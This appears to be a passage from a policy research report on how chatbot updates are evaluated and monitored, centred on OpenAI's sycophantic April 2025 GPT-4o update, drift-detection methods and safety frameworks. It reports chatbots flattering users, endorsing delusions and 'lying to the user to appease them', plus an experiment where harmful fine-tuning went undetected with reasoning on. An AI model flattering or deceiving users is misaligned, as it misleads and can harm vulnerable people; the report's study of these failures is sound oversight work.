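*LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that GPT-5, tested through the API in August 2025, showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. In October, under the same model name, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar factor. Different teams ran the two sets of tests, so differences in method could explain some of the change. But GPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times, which makes a real change in GPT-5 more likely.

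More frequent tests can also show when a change happened. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeatedly asked chatbots to score political actions over several weeks. For most chatbots, scores taken 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores one day apart. For Mistral, the difference rose from 0.67 points at one day apart to about 1.0 at 25 days, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month. The chatbots could search the web in the weeks before an election, so some of the smaller shifts may reflect the news.

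The one-day comparison matters because chatbots give varying answers even when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that every such study needs a null test, in which researchers compare two sets of answers from the same version. He asks how to interpret a rise in harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers from each version, that is a rise from 4 harmful answers to 9, and the formula used earlier for A/B tests gives a z of about 1.4, which is not statistically significant.

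Kaplan also found that a test can miss a real change because of the settings it uses. He trained two small open models on medical advice that was partly harmful. One of them normally reasoned before answering, and even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour had clearly worsened. Kaplan induced these changes himself rather than studying a company's updates, but OpenAI now gives paying ChatGPT users a slider for how much the model reasons, so testing at one setting may not be enough.

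### Cheaper signals and user reports

Grading thousands of answers is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheaper alarm that does not look at full answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one, and some APIs reveal the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and repeat this several times. They then compare the average log probabilities from two periods:

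S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

where *n* is the number of different tokens that appear in the results and āᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in each period. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same. To judge whether S is unusually large, the researchers shuffle the readings between the two periods many times and count how often chance alone produces a gap as big.

In trials on 290 slightly altered open models, the method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. The team then tracked 189 real API services for more than four months and found likely changes, including nine across 14 services at the hosting company Fireworks and 11 across 71 at another, Chutes.

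Monitoring a model's output probabilities can show that something changed, but not whether the cause was retraining, a new prompt or different hardware, or whether the change affected users at all. Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, supplied the necessary probabilities. Ordinary chatbot apps show only text, so outsiders have to rely on repeated prompts and on what users notice.

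Some users notice problems in how chatbots behave. On 8 July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Grok had shifted to the right. Lucas Hansen, an outside expert, attributed the shift to a change xAI had made to the system prompt that Monday. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some people tested ChatGPT with business ideas they knew were bad, asked the same question in different ways, or compared its answers with those of Claude and Gemini.

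These reports are more useful for noticing a problem than for dating it. One user in the study recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May had become too agreeable. If the user meant April 2025, this account is almost backwards, because OpenAI withdrew that month's update for sycophancy. The user may have changed what they talked about, built up more memory in their account or misremembered.

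### Published tests and the product in use

Before applying a published safety result to a chatbot, a reader needs to know whether the chatbot still uses the version the developer tested, with the same system prompt and filters. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection between the tested and deployed systems a chain of custody. They found that outsiders could not verify it at any of the nine developers, although seven published numerical safety results and six compared results between versions.

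OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives detailed results for models it calls gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking but doesn't identify the dated API version that produced them. Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard. It stated that it had tested the released version of Claude Opus 4.7, though some of the results on dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions. Even in that case, outsiders couldn't check that the model answering them was the one in the report.

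An outdated test result can make a service look more or less harmful than it is. The August 2025 tests of GPT-5's API would probably have overstated how harmful the same service was in October. After a change like Grok's in July, an older result would have made the chatbot look safer than it was.

Independent testing could fill some of the gap, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking or set broader limits on competitive use that might cover it. One person scored the developers' documents and a co-author checked the evidence, so others might read some of these clauses differently.

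Part of the problem has a technical solution. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents that changes if they do. A researcher can record the hash during a test and later check whether the deployment has changed. A chatbot developer could do something similar, but the hash would have to cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights.

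Abraham and Bucknall also propose that developers log every change to components such as prompts, filters and routing within a fixed period. This would help with deliberate edits, but in July 2025 xAI apparently did not know that its update had revived the old instructions, so a log that depended on staff reporting their own changes would probably have missed those instructions. A record of the full text Grok received before each reply would have contained all three lines.

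## Which updates the developers' safety frameworks cover

A developer that logged every change would still have to decide which ones need a safety review. For the most dangerous capabilities, AI companies set rules for that decision in their safety frameworks. A framework has triggers, which are the events that require an evaluation, and a list of harms to evaluate. An update can fall outside the triggers or cause a harm that isn't on the list.

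OpenAI adopted the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the GPT-4o update. The company apparently still uses that version, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, links to the April 2025 announcement when it classes the Astra model as the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. That version may be replaced soon, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new one was under way.

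In May 2026, OpenAI released a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares the two frameworks.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
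| New model | Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release; agents that substantially extend what AI can do | Models that meet the legal definitions |
| Capability jump | Incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | New report if further post-training materially changes capabilities and undermines the case that risks are acceptable |
| Changed deployment | Significant changes, such as releasing the weights, that make earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable | New report if new uses or integrations materially increase risk and undermine that case |
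| Added computing power | No trigger | Part of the legal definitions |
| Elapsed time | No trigger for a model | Decision every six months on whether to update the report, for the most capable models |
| Harms | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |

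Anthropic's framework has a similarly high bar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February 2026 with a third version, which it called a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The latest text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes rules on the scope, timing and external review of the company's Risk Reports. In GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

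Anthropic lists five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. To check whether an update to Claude received the review it should have, a reader needs to know which version was in force when the update was released.

### OpenAI's rule for incremental updates

OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any "new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, such as High for cybersecurity, unless a Safeguards Report already addresses the resulting risk. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how the company will prevent a capable model from causing severe harm.

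OpenAI's framework would require a review of a retraining that made ChatGPT much better at hacking, even if OpenAI never announced it, but might not require one for a new model with a new name. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that, the week of the update, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

If the framework covers a model, OpenAI runs automated tests called scalable evaluations, which it designed partly to keep up with frequent releases. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper study involving human experts. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision,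 and the board can reverse it.

A footnote in OpenAI's safety framework sets the default for most small updates. If the company fine-tunes a model it has already found to be below High capability, the new version "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless the company has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

This default has a weakness, because developers usually discover unexpected increases in capability by testing for them. OpenAI's ordinary offline evaluations, in subjects such as maths and coding, might hint at an increase, but they are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, but only if somebody notices the ambiguity and brings the case to the group.

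Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to this part of the framework the day after it appeared. He wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall that the company had updated the document. Eight days later, OpenAI started rolling out a retrained GPT-4o.

### The rule applied to the April 2025 update

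The GPT-4o update was clearly an updated deployment, so whether the framework covered it depends on how likely it was to reach High in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. OpenAI wrote in the framework that even its most advanced models, tested without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. GPT-4o was nearly a year old by then and not among the most advanced. OpenAI claimed better scientific and mathematical problem-solving in the release note, so the model's capabilities had probably risen a little. But to expect it to reach High, OpenAI would have had to believe that an update focused largely on personality had raised its capabilities above those of newer, stronger models.

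The footnote's exemption also requires that OpenAI had earlier found the original GPT-4o to be below High. OpenAI must have done so if it followed its own rules. Goldman and Kahn report that under the previous framework the company had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, and it released GPT-4o in May 2024.

The update therefore probably fell outside the framework, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Safety Advisory Group considered it or whether any internal test suggested a jump in capability.

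If OpenAI had run the framework's tests anyway, the results would almost certainly not have stopped the release. The biological tests examine whether a model helps with making a weapon, from the initial idea to releasing the agent. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would. Flattering people does not worsen a model's result on either measure.

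The method of testing makes this even less likely. OpenAI wants to know the most that an attacker could get out of a model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools and settings. That is a sensible way to measure a capability, which is what a model can do when pushed. But sycophancy is a disposition, something a model tends to do without being pushed, and the testers deliberately set aside the model's ordinary behaviour.

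### Persuasion and the five criteria

Until April 2025, OpenAI also tracked persuasion, the category closest to sycophancy. OpenAI's recent models had already reached the medium level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI dropped the category from its new framework and said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

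OpenAI's old framework would have blocked the update only if the model had become much more persuasive, as well as more flattering. If Adler described the change to the framework correctly, OpenAI's earlier commitments would have required it to test a fine-tuned model, including for persuasion. But a persuasion test measures whether a model can change people's minds, while a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what they already think. The update could also have scored "medium" for persuasion and gone ahead, as earlier models had.

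OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its five criteria for a tracked category but did not say which ones it failed. The next table applies the criteria to sycophancy, with OpenAI's definitions in the middle column.

| Criterion | Definition | Sycophancy in a consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Arguable: a chatbot endorses a delusion or a dangerous impulse, and the user acts on it |
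| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly: graders can score flattery, but its link to grave injury is uncertain |
| Severe | A plausible threat model at the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Unknown |
| Net new | Impossible at the same scale or cost with tools from 2021 and no frontier AI | Arguable: personal flattery for hundreds of millions of people is new, but delusions and bad decisions are not |
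| Instantaneous or irremediable | Felt immediately, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Mostly not: the harm can build up over weeks, and the developer can withdraw the model |

An update could meet the severity criterion by gravely injuring a very small share of users, since OpenAI's definition does not require all the injuries to come from a single event. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 2,000 grave injuries would mean one for every 250,000 users. Nobody has shown that the update caused harm on that scale, but an A/B test could easily miss a harm so rare.

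The last criterion is harder for sycophancy to meet. It suits a pathogen, which no one can recall once it is released. A company can replace a flattering model within a day, as OpenAI did, although that does not help a user who has already been irreversibly harmed. By these criteria, OpenAI had a defensible reason to leave sycophancy out of the framework, provided another process dealt with it.

### The Model Spec and the question of a breach

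A developer breaches its framework when it fails to do something it committed to do, such as testing a covered model or adding safeguards to a model rated High before release. Going by the published text of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI did not breach it with the April update. OpenAI also did not have to publish test results, because it had committed to doing so only for major deployments. A record showing that staff expected a large increase in capability and that the company skipped the tests anyway would change this judgment, but no such record is public.

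The Model Spec describes good behaviour rather than setting rules for release. According to OpenAI, the updated GPT-4o behaved in a way the Spec discourages, but the company had not publicly committed to withholding every model that departed from the Spec. Such a promise would have been difficult to keep, since every chatbot departs from its specification some of the time.

OpenAI (2025) also made a broader promise in a progress report for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It wrote that it tracked, assessed and mitigated "a wide range of non-frontier risks", with safeguards that included external testing and rigorous evaluations. This promise is too general to show a breach, because OpenAI did evaluate the update and had not promised to test for any particular kind of behaviour.

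The absence of a breach is a weak defence, though. When OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, it named the Model Spec as one of the places where it would handle the risk. The Spec could reduce that risk only if someone checked whether models followed it, and the deployment process had no test for whether they followed its advice on sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI conceded that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" without strong evaluations. It also admitted that its process for reviewing behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked.

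OpenAI's framework mentions something like sycophancy once, in passing. In an appendix on models that might cause a catastrophe on their own initiative, it gives "lying to the user to appease them" as evidence that a model does not reliably follow instructions. The company would use such evidence to decide whether a highly capable model was under control, but it does not list the user's own loss as a harm.

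### Bypassed review or a missing test

There are two competing explanations for the GPT-4o episode. One is that OpenAI treated a consequential change as a small one, so the update missed the thorough review that a major model would have received. The other is that the thorough review would not have caught the problem either, because it included no test for sycophancy.

There is good evidence that developers have wide discretion over which models count as major. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models. GPT-4.1 was a recent example. OpenAI nearly endorsed the bypass explanation when it wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

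But the bypass explanation is sufficient only if OpenAI tested its major releases of the time for sycophancy and did not test the GPT-4o update. The best comparison is with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI launched with a full system card nine days before the update. OpenAI's account of the rollback gives no sign that it tested major releases for sycophancy. The company wrote that its deployment process had no sycophancy evaluation, and it did not describe a fuller process for major models.

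Treating the GPT-4o update as a major launch would therefore have added red teaming, a public report and tests for severe misuse. Red teaming might have exposed the flattery, but OpenAI would still have had to act on the finding, and according to the Times, it released HH despite a similar warning from its own staff.

Later major releases provide another check on the missing-test explanation because they show what happens when the test exists. OpenAI reported sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025, three months after promising to treat behavioural problems as launch-blocking, so in principle a bad enough score could have stopped the release. GPT-5 scored much better than GPT-4o but was still sycophantic. Testing alone therefore does not remove the problem, because the result depends on how much sycophancy the developer is willing to accept.

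Sycophancy has not kept a clear place in the published tests since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied a family of three major models in July 2026, has no section on it. OpenAI may have measured sycophancy without reporting it or counted it under another heading. The card does have a section on related harms, in which simulated users hold long conversations with each model and try to draw out bad replies. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies:

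| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 82.0% | 99.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Self-harm | 86.8% | 85.6% |

OpenAI built these conversations around cases that its models handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though its self-harm score was the lowest of the seven models compared. The difference from GPT-5.5 is small and may be noise. The card gives no pass mark for these conversations, so readers cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

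Another method in the card would work well for testing sycophancy. Before launch, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply in each, and used an automated grader to check for violations. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and judged that the model still met its safety bar. This simulation uses messages from ordinary users rather than attackers, and nobody receives the experimental replies. A developer could have graded HH's replies for flattery in the same way before any user received them.

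On this evidence, the missing test explains the April failure better than the bypass does. OpenAI could have declared the update a major release, run every test its framework required and still released a chatbot that told users their bad ideas were brilliant. The bypass better explains other cases, such as the May 2025 incident in which someone at xAI got around code review to change Grok's prompt.

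### The argument over severe harms

OpenAI's main reason for the high bar, given in a footnote to the framework, is that it wants the most severe risks to receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), similarly presents the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The framework can require OpenAI to halt development of a model, and a company that did this for every fault in tone would release very little or stop taking the rule seriously.

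OpenAI also argues that persuasion needs society-wide solutions, such as standards that show where content came from. An AI safety researcher from outside the company, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision. He said it seemed reasonable to deal with malicious uses through the terms of service, because persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the danger of a chemical or biological attack.

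Other experts were less convinced. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be "existentially dangerous to individuals" such as children or people who know little about AI. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was just trying to increase revenue. Bogen worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models come close to posing it.

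Radsch's objection is the most relevant to the GPT-4o case. Terms of service restrict what users may do, but the people a sycophantic chatbot harms usually aren't breaking any rules. A definition based on thousands of casualties also gives little weight to harm that affects people one at a time, though the total may be large.

But her objection doesn't show that sycophancy belongs in a framework about catastrophes. Anthropic had a sycophancy test in 2022, before it had a safety framework, so a developer can test for sycophancy without a framework requiring it. The separate process needs a test, someone responsible for it and the power to stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI had written rules for who would assess a model's ability to help with a bioweapon and what would happen after a bad result. It had no comparable rules for sycophancy, only testers whose concerns it could set aside.

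### A similar update under the current rules

The Frontier Governance Framework partly brings back persuasion, now called "harmful manipulation". OpenAI defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. A chatbot that flatters each user separately does not clearly fit this description.

The manipulation category also has little effect before a release. OpenAI has set three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this view, since OpenAI withdrew HH within days once the flattery became obvious. But GG, the version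 it restored, stayed in use until August despite evidence that it was sycophantic too. Monitoring is useful only for harms the company has decided to look for, and at the time OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress.

The new triggers would probably not have led to a full assessment of HH either. Under the 2026 document, OpenAI must reconsider its published report if further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities in a way that undermines its case for accepting the risk. A change in tone would not ordinarily count. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, which leaves the decision to the company. The six-monthly check is too infrequent for changes like these. HH was in general use for about four days and GG for a little over four months in total, so both could have been released and withdrawn between two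 checks.

The older framework now applies differently to small updates, however, because OpenAI's models have become more capable. The company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The footnote that exempts fine-tuned models applies only when the original model was below High, so it does not exempt a retrained GPT-5.6. Such an update may still not need a new review, because an existing Safeguards Report may already cover the risk. For High models, OpenAI also requires a formal process in which staff authorise, document and test changes before deployment and can reverse them. This process is a security control designed to protect against attackers, and it does not require a sycophancy test.

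Personality changes may matter more for these models even by the framework's own standards. One safeguard OpenAI lists for a High model is training it to refuse dangerous requests, and retraining the model to please people could weaken those refusals. The warmth training that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested did not weaken refusals, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that training on users' approval could override earlier safety training.

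## How OpenAI has reviewed small updates since the rollback

OpenAI's safety frameworks do not require a sycophancy test for an ordinary chatbot update, so protection against another update like HH depends on separate promises that OpenAI made on 2 May 2025. The company has since changed ChatGPT's default model many times and published test results for some of those changes, so outsiders can check part of its record.

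### The promises of May 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would formally approve a model's behaviour before every launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could stop a release even if A/B results looked good and the evidence against the model was indirect or came from testers' judgement.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and give more weight to staff who try out the model.
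- In some cases, users could volunteer to try an update before its release, in what OpenAI called an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to announce changes is the easiest to check, and the company seems to have kept it fairly well. It disclosed the January 2026 edit to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt, and on 10 February it told users that a new version of the same model would be "more measured and grounded in tone", which gave them some idea of what to look for.

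In its announcements, OpenAI has been less forthcoming about limitations. When it announced an update to GPT-6 Pro on 16 October 2026, it listed faster replies, better use of tools, and several agents working in parallel as improvements, but mentioned no weaknesses. Its 7 October release note for GPT-6 also described no weaknesses in the models' answers. For those, readers had to find the system card published the same day, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), which has sections on factual errors, mental health and deception.

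There is little sign of the volunteer trials OpenAI promised. The October 2026 release notes announce early versions of several features, such as exchanging text messages with an AI agent, but no volunteer trial of an ordinary chat model. This does not break the promise, because OpenAI promised trials only "in some cases".

OpenAI's promise to block bad launches is the hardest to check, because the public won't know about a blocked update unless the company discloses it. The best available evidence is what OpenAI did when its own tests showed that an update had made something worse.

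### A warmer GPT-5

The first notable change of tone after the rollback came in August 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5 felt cold. OpenAI made it less formal and more likely to use phrases such as "good question" and "great start", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. The company said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

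OpenAI had no such test in its deployment process in April, so this suggests it had kept its promise to add one. But The Decoder's report includes no figures, and an average score could obscure a problem that occurs only in certain conversations. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training a model to be warm increased its errors most when users were sad or believed something false. OpenAI would need to test those conversations separately to know whether the friendlier GPT-5 had the same weakness.

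### The October 2025 update for people in distress

On 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated the default model to recognise signs of distress, respond with care and guide people towards offline support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions and reports that responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour decreased by 65% to 80%.

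This is a large improvement if the measurements are sound, but OpenAI both set the standard and reported the result. The percentage also doesn't show how common the bad responses were. If the older version gave 10 bad responses per 1,000 relevant messages, the new one would give between 2 and 3.5.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an outside study, reported that GPT-5 improved between August and October, which fits the timing of OpenAI's update. However, the study tested GPT-5 through the API, while OpenAI described a change to the default model in ChatGPT, so the update may not have caused the improvement.

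OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, 24 days after deploying the update. It might not have published one under its practice in May, when it reserved system cards for big new launches. Still, hundreds of millions of people used the new version for more than three weeks before outsiders could read the results. OpenAI has since become faster, publishing reports on its updates of 6 August, 7 October and 29 October 2026 on the day it announced each update.

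### A worse self-harm score

The August 2026 update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), treats the new versions as distinct from the July models of the same names and reports separate tests of them. Several tests compare them with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. Readers can therefore see how one small update differed from another, which they could not do with GPT-4o in April 2025.

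GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 Instant in many of the results. It scored 55.0 out of 100 on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, up from 51.4. Its rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower on prompts chosen to be difficult. It performed about as well as the older model on most kinds of disallowed content, except gore and sexual content. OpenAI added a filter to stop graphic sexual material from reaching users.

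But Sol did significantly worse on self-harm in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad replies. OpenAI also ran an online experiment and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the two results differed.

This closely resembles the case OpenAI described in May 2025, when it committed to blocking launches over worrying indirect measurements even if live results looked good. However, the August 2026 decision was easier to defend than the April 2025 release of HH, for which the favourable evidence was that users liked the model. This time, OpenAI had looked for the harmful responses themselves, and its offline test used deliberately difficult conversations that do not represent ordinary use.

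How reassuring the online result is depends on the size of the experiment, which OpenAI did not report with it. Suppose each arm had 100,000 users, 150 of whom showed signs of suicidal thinking, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users. If the old version gave 15 of these users a bad reply and the new version gave 20, the formula for comparing two arms gives a z of only about 0.8, so the company would see no significant change even though bad replies had risen by a third.

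OpenAI ran its safety tests with the models' reasoning at the lowest level because that represents most use. The results may not hold for paying users who choose a higher level.

OpenAI may have fixed the self-harm problem since then. By October 2026, it said its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The article does not name the models, so the earlier one may not be the August version of Sol.

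### Shorter answers and more errors in GPT-6 Luna

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae (2026), a Spanish-language news site, reported that the new version went to free users, subscribers to the low-cost Go plan and logged-out ChatGPT users. Plus and Pro subscribers would get it only after reaching their message limit for GPT-6.

In an addendum to the model's system card, OpenAI reported that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of its measures. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart but gave exact health scores in tables. The table below combines the October scores, as Infobae reported them, with those in OpenAI's August card.

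| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | – | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The 3.05-point drop on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle mental health situations, is probably not due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the older version's standard error is similar, the drop is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference between the two scores (z ≈ 2.2).

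The August scores need more caution because they come from a different document, and OpenAI may have changed details of the tests in between. If the scores are comparable, the default model for free users lost about five points on HealthBench over two updates in under three months. It would also have fallen below GPT-5.3 Instant, an older model that scored 49.6 in the August card. A company that compares each update only with the last one can miss a gradual decline like this.

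Shorter answers alone do not explain the lower health scores. The average answer shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, but OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores to avoid favouring long answers. In August, the adjustment on the main test was 2.99 points for every 500 characters. If that rate still applied and the reported lengths come from the main test, the adjustment favoured the shorter answers by about 2.3 points. Without it, the score would have fallen by about 4.5 points, twice the published drop.

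The factual errors may also be more serious than they first appear. In August, OpenAI used three sets of prompts and measured errors on each in two ways: the share of claims that were wrong, and the share of replies with at least one error. The six October measures are probably the same. A shorter reply usually makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to contain an error. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in a reply with 20 claims is

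1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

Cutting the number of claims by 12% would reduce the share of faulty replies to about 16.2%. For that share to rise instead, the error rate per claim would have to increase by more than about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why more errors in shorter answers suggest a real loss of accuracy.

OpenAI lacked a test for the problem in April 2025, but it did not have that excuse this time. It measured the losses and disclosed them on the day of the update, which is a clear improvement. But what it published does not show how it decided that the losses were acceptable. In 2025 it had said that hallucination could block a launch, yet it released this update even though the rate of factual errors rose on every measure. OpenAI may have set a limit that the new version stayed within, or weighed the overall gains and losses case by case.

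Readers also can't judge the update's benefit. According to Infobae, the AI website Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's announcement had no example conversations or comparative results on flattery. OpenAI published detailed figures for what got worse but apparently none for flattery, one of the main things it was trying to improve.

The update's benefits might justify a loss of about two points on HealthBench, and about four on its harder questions. People might read and understand a shorter answer better, and less flattery could help users who need someone to disagree with them. But less flattery does not have to reduce accuracy. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained models to answer in a cold, direct style, errors did not consistently increase. OpenAI could have kept working on the update until it was both less flattering and as accurate as the version it replaced. Infobae reported no emergency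 that would have made waiting dangerous.

### Competition and the return of GPT-4o

While OpenAI was improving its tests, it was also under pressure to make ChatGPT more popular. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, the same month as the update for people in distress. He told employees that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and one goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, as competition from Google grew, Sam Altman declared a "code red" to focus the company on improving ChatGPT.

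Small updates are an obvious way to pursue the growth target. An update that raised the daily return rate from 50% to 51% would increase daily users by 2%, so three updates of that size would more than meet the target. A team with that target has a strong reason to want a candidate like HH to pass review. But a team can also attract users with a better product, without flattering them, and there is no public evidence that either alert led OpenAI to release an update it would otherwise have stopped.

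GPT-4o's history shows how users can add to this pressure. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it for paying users after protests. The company kept offering GPT-4o for about six months, until it retired the model and several other older ones from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. On OpenAI's own test, GPT-4o was about three times as sycophantic as GPT-5.

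Offering GPT-4o as an option was less risky than making it the default again, because people had to choose it. Many were adults who knew both models and preferred the older one, and some were so attached to it that losing it suddenly could have hurt them. But attachment was also one of the dangers, because the people who went out of their way to keep GPT-4o probably included many who relied on it emotionally. As a group, they may have been at greater risk than the average user.

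OpenAI had promised to approve behaviour "for each launch", which does not clearly cover bringing back an old model. A rule written only for new models would not cover that, even though it changes users' experience as much as an update does.

### Independent tests of newer models

Outside researchers have found that newer models behave better than GPT-4o. Digital Trends, summarising an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes two examples. A study involving researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

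These results are valuable because they don't rely on OpenAI's own tests. They make it harder to argue that optimizing for engagement has made ChatGPT steadily more flattering. But many changes separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparisons can't show whether OpenAI reviewed any one update well. OpenAI could have released and later replaced a bad update in between. Transluce's result also concerns the model OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers in August 2026, while free users got Luna.

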